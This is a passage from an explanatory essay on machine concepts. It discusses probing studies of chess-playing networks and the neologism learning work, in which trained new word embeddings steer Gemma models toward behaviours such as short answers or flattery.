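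Lomasov and colleagues conclude that deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" and that strong play fundamentally conflicts with human concepts. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this, but there is a simpler explanation. The network has to choose a move, so early layers may use control of the centre to compare the options, and later layers may need only the result. Discarding information in this way doesn't make a representation alien, since an invariant feature for "dog" also discards the dog's position.

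McGrath and colleagues had seen the same pattern for a few concepts in AlphaZero, including threats and differences in material. They considered whether later layers had used the information and then discarded it, or had encoded it in a way that a linear probe could not read. Other concepts did not fade, and the probes' accuracy at detecting that the opponent could checkmate in one move rose throughout AlphaZero's network.

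Lomasov and colleagues tried a small non-linear probe that read the whole input sequence, and its accuracy fell with depth too. But it was less accurate than the simpler probes in nearly all comparisons, so this fall is weak evidence that the information was gone. The probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

The experiment compares the layers of one network, not networks of different strengths, so it also can't show that networks become less human-like as they get better at chess. AlphaZero's training offers a more direct comparison. As the program improved, many human concepts became easier to read. McGrath and colleagues found that a few, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, later became harder to read again. This resembles the rise and fall that Olah predicted, though only for a few concepts and only for linear probes.

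Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. The best type of probe, trained on standard chess, was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, depending on the concept. They attribute the drop to patterns the network had memorised. But the probe had learned only from standard positions, so it may have relied on cues that accompany a concept in standard chess but not in Chess960. The network does play much worse in Chess960, which gives their explanation some independent support.

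To show that the deep layers contain alien concepts, researchers would have to find those concepts, not just fail to find familiar ones. They could start by removing an early representation of a human concept, such as centre control, and checking whether the network's moves change. If they do, the network uses that concept even though it disappears in later layers. Researchers could then search the deeper layers for other concepts, as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero, and test whether people can learn them.

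### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by example, partly because any description would use words that people already associate with other ideas. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to add new words, and they have a method for giving a new word a meaning that a language model can use.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it. Hewitt and colleagues add a made-up word to requests, as in "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with an answer that shows the intended concept and one that does not. They then adjust the word's embedding to make the first kind of answer more likely. They change nothing else in the model, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the new word.

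The first two experiments taught human concepts to a Gemma model. One new word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length, which ordinary instructions had never achieved. Another made its answers more varied. Without this word, the model usually gave 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 attempts had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. The word increased this chance considerably.

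The third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" the new word. Gemma rated the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2. The answers to a recipe request suggested what the word might mean, since the "extremely" version used rich, effusive language and the "extremely not" version refused to help. A person could learn something from this about what the model rates highly, but the difference in ratings was small.

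Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly with a later Gemma model. They trained one new word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per word. They then asked the model what each word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by asking twelve open questions. A stronger model condensed the answers to the open questions into a description. To check these explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or description and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

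Each version's score is the percentage of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. For example, the model normally wrote 42.9 sentences and the examples for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2, so an instruction that produced 22 sentences would score about 50%.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
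| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The descriptions were often nearly as effective, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words. The main exception was the frequent use of "like", where the description closed only a third of the gap. For this model, existing language could often express what a new word did, which weakens the case for needing new words.

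Some of the synonyms were strange. In an informal test, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its responses fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not expect it to affect the models this way, given its ordinary meaning.

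The researchers started each new embedding from an ordinary word, and some of the model's synonyms probably come from that word rather than from the concept the model learned. For short answers they started from "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For the frequent use of "like" they started from "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

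A harder experiment combined three new words, one each for answers that were short, contained numbers, or had a higher probability under a stronger Gemini model. The last concept, called "likely", is the closest to a machine-only one. People can understand its definition, but they would struggle to tell to which of two good answers Gemini would assign a higher probability. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the new word. When all three properties were requested at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

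These experiments show that people can use new words to control a model, but they don't test whether people understand the words. Putting a description back into a request tests only its effect on the model, so a description could pass while making no sense to a human reader, as "lack" nearly did. Later work has also focused mostly on controlling models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses new words to steer models while training few parameters, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses them to give models new skills that they can combine.

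A new word also need not correspond to any single feature inside the model. Its embedding comes from examples of behaviour, which several internal features might produce together. "Flattery" could involve one feature for praise, another for enthusiasm and a third for agreement. A person who learned the word could ask for flattering answers without knowing about these features. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words do not guarantee faithful explanations, and judge a word by whether it helps people and models communicate.

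Others would prefer a complete map of a network's features and the connections between them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such maps will be hard to make for large models and may not explain much. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not fully understand how it works. This is a good argument against relying on a map alone, but having a word for flattery is not enough to explain why a model flatters its users.

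Researchers could test the proposal on people with existing methods. They could train a word on a concept like "likely", show volunteers answers produced with and without it, and ask them to sort new answers into the same two kinds. Some volunteers would learn the new word, others would get a description in ordinary language, and a third group would see only the examples. If the word helps people understand the concept, the first group should sort the answers more accurately than the third. Comparing the first group with the second would show whether the word helps more than a longer description does.
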